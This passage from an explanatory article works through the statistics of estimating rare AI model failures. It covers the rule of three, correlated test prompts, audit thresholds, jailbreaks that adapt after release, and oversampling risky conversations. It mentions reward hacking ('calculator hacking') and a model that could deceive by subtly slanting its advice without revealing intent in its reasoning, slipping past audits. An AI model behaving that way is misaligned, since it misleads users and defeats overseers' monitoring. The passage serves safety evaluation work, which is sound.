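| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 12% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 81% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 98% | 37% | Under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10 million | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 99% | 90.5% |

Kaur also calculates how much a clean result should change a tester's mind. Suppose a tester thinks a model's failure rate is equally likely to be one in 1,000 prompts or one in 2,000. After 520 prompts without a failure, the probability of the higher rate falls only from 50% to about 44%. If the two possible rates are instead one in 100 and one in 200, it falls to about 7%. A test set of ordinary size can therefore provide good evidence about common failures but almost none about rare ones.

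The limit for a single kind of harm depends on how many prompts concern that harm. If only 20 of the 520 prompts concerned weapons (an invented figure), the limit for weapons would be about 14%. The limit also depends on the grader, and would double if the grader missed half of all failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, similarly recommends asking how thoroughly a trial looked for side effects before drawing conclusions from their absence.

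In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) applied the rule of three to real conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot from Slingshot AI, which employs several of the researchers. Clinicians reviewed 600 random conversations. Six involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and Ash provided crisis resources in all six. With no failures in 600 conversations, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.50%. But Ash could have failed in this way in only six of them, and the limit for those six is 39%, so the random sample is weak evidence about how Ash treats people at risk.

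In a targeted search of 20,000 conversations with Ash, a model flagged 800, and clinicians read the ones that Ash's own safety classifier had not flagged. In three of these, the user discussed self-harm and Ash gave no crisis resources. A random sample of 600 conversations would have had about a 9% chance of including any of the three.

### Why templates reduce the number of trials

All these calculations assume independent trials, but prompts built from one template tend to succeed or fail together. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, showed how strong this effect can be by filling in templates for school maths problems with different names and numbers. On a template that asked how many of a juggler's golf balls were blue, about 82% of the failures by gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. A tester who wrote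 a hundred versions with other fractions would have missed most of these failures and learned little more than from the first version alone.

In the extreme case where all ten versions of each request always get the same result, 520 prompts amount to 52 trials, and the upper limit rises from 0.57% to 5.6%. With the correlation of 0.1 used earlier, they amount to about 274 independent prompts, and the limit is roughly 1.1%. Kaur treats this conversion as an approximation and recommends a statistical model that includes the correlation directly.

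Conversations in samples of real traffic can also be far from independent. In WildChat-4.8M, for example, one person's app sent the same instructions thousands of times.

### OpenAI's threshold for new kinds of failure

Williams and colleagues' threshold for new kinds of misaligned behaviour is about 0.003% of turns. It is based on a similar calculation and assumes that their audit catches anything that appears ten times in about 700,000 conversations. A failure expected to appear ten times will often appear only seven or eight times by chance, so the threshold has to be higher than ten in 700,000.

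They allowed for up to ten new kinds of failure and accepted a 5% chance of missing any of them, or 0.5% for each kind. The threshold is therefore the rate at which

P(fewer than 10 occurrences in 700,000) = 0.5%

This requires an average of 20 occurrences in 700,000, which is 0.00286%, or one in 35,000. On a service with a billion replies a day, a failure just below that rate would happen more than 28,000 times a day.

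The assumption about ten occurrences is hard to check. The only direct evidence for it is that the audit would have caught calculator hacking, which was fairly common. If the audit needed 100 examples to recognise a pattern, the threshold would rise to about 0.018%, more than six times as high. Some failures might escape the audit however often they occur. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that detecting deception often depends on the model revealing its intent in its written reasoning. If a model subtly slanted its advice hundreds of times without mentioning this in its reasoning, each case might look like an honest mistake.

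A larger sample also brings more false alarms. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which 0.1% of content breaks a rule and a grader wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. About half of the flagged content is then acceptable. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a grader that wrongly flags one in 100,000 would produce about 100 false alarms for each real case. People would have to check the flagged conversations before using the count.

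### What past traffic can't contain

People who want to misuse a model adapt to it after its release. Replaying old conversations misses this, because the attacks in them were aimed at the old model and no attacker can learn from the new model's refusal and try again. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, warn that rare inputs may become much more likely when people deliberately seek them out. A prompt that nobody had used before a release could spread as widely as the jailbreaks that WildChat users copied from the internet, and the original estimate of one in 10 million would then be far too low.

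Old logs also lack uses that only a new model makes possible. Few people ask a model to do a day's work on a company's servers until they think it can. Requests for work that would take a person more than a day were still rare among Codex users in December 2025, so a replay of that month's sessions would have included few of the large jobs that many users were requesting by May. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) expresses the hope that past queries will represent future ones for many kinds of risk, and suggests small beta tests as another source of prompts. A beta test could show what people try with a new ability, but a small one would again miss rare failures.

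Logs can also leave out the conversations most likely to involve severe misuse. OpenAI's study excludes Temporary Chats and people who don't let the company use their data, and someone planning a crime has a reason to choose either option. To use invented figures, suppose the excluded conversations make up 20% of traffic but contain 80% of the severe misuse. The rate of severe misuse in the remaining logs would be a quarter of the true rate, and sampling more of those logs would not correct the error.

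### What a curated test of a severe harm establishes

If testers can repeatedly get a model to write a working plan for poisoning a water supply, the developer knows its safeguards can fail, even if no user has sent a similar prompt. When a harm could kill many people, this may be enough to justify stronger safeguards before anyone knows how often the failure would occur.

Showing that nobody can make a model do something is harder, because testers may fail only because they weren't skilled enough. Kaur suggests trying the same procedure on a model known to have the dangerous ability. Suppose testers succeed in 90% of attempts against unsafe models and in 10% against acceptably safe ones. One complete attempt that fails then reduces the odds that a model is unsafe by a factor of nine. A fixed test of whether a model fails once in 1,000 prompts or once in 2,000 would need about 4,400 prompts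 to provide equally strong evidence. But if the procedure succeeds equally often against safe and unsafe models, its failure provides no evidence.

Testers can also miss what a model is capable of by sampling too few replies. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked five open models the 313 questions in StrongREJECT without any jailbreak. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions when sampled once per question, and at least one harmful answer to 74% when sampled 10,000 times per question. Some of that increase may come from grader errors, because a grader that wrongly flags one reply in 10,000 would wrongly flag about 63% of the questions at least once over that many replies. Even so, one refusal is weak evidence that a model will always refuse.

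None of these tests measures how often a failure will happen in use, which also depends on how common the requests that trigger it are. A model that fails on 2% of requests about weapons will fail in one conversation out of 500,000 if one in 10,000 contains such a request, and in one out of 500 million if one in 10 million does.

The wording people choose can matter just as much. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each question 25 times without trying to jailbreak the target. For one question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimated chance of a harmful reply from Microsoft's Phi-4 was about five in a trillion with the original wording and 1.5 in 1,000 with the most harmful rewording. The worst of 25 rewordings exaggerates the effect of a typical change, but the failure rate for one prompt can be a very poor guide to the rate for a slightly different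 one.

### Oversampling risky conversations

Williams and colleagues suggest that future simulations could include more conversations likely to cause failures and then correct for the skew. Suppose a classifier marks 10,000 of 10 million conversations as risky, and a developer replays 5,000 of those and 5,000 of the rest. The developer has tested half of the risky conversations and about one in 2,000 of the others, so each failure counts as two in the first group and about 2,000 in the second. Dividing the weighted total by 10 million gives an estimate of the overall failure rate. Dobi and colleagues have used a similar method at Pinterest every day for over a year to estimate how often users see prohibited posts. Kim and colleagues used it on their maths problems, with a program that learned which versions of each problem a model tended to get wrong and tested those more often. This took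 up to 156 times fewer model runs than choosing versions at random to reach the same precision. Neither study used real chatbot conversations.

The estimate can still be very uncertain if the classifier misses some dangerous conversations. If the 5,000 ordinary-looking ones produce no failures, the failure rate among such conversations could still be as high as 0.06% by the rule of three, or about 6,000 undetected failures in the full 10 million. A developer can reduce that uncertainty by testing more ordinary-looking conversations, but no weighting can correct for conversations that were never logged.
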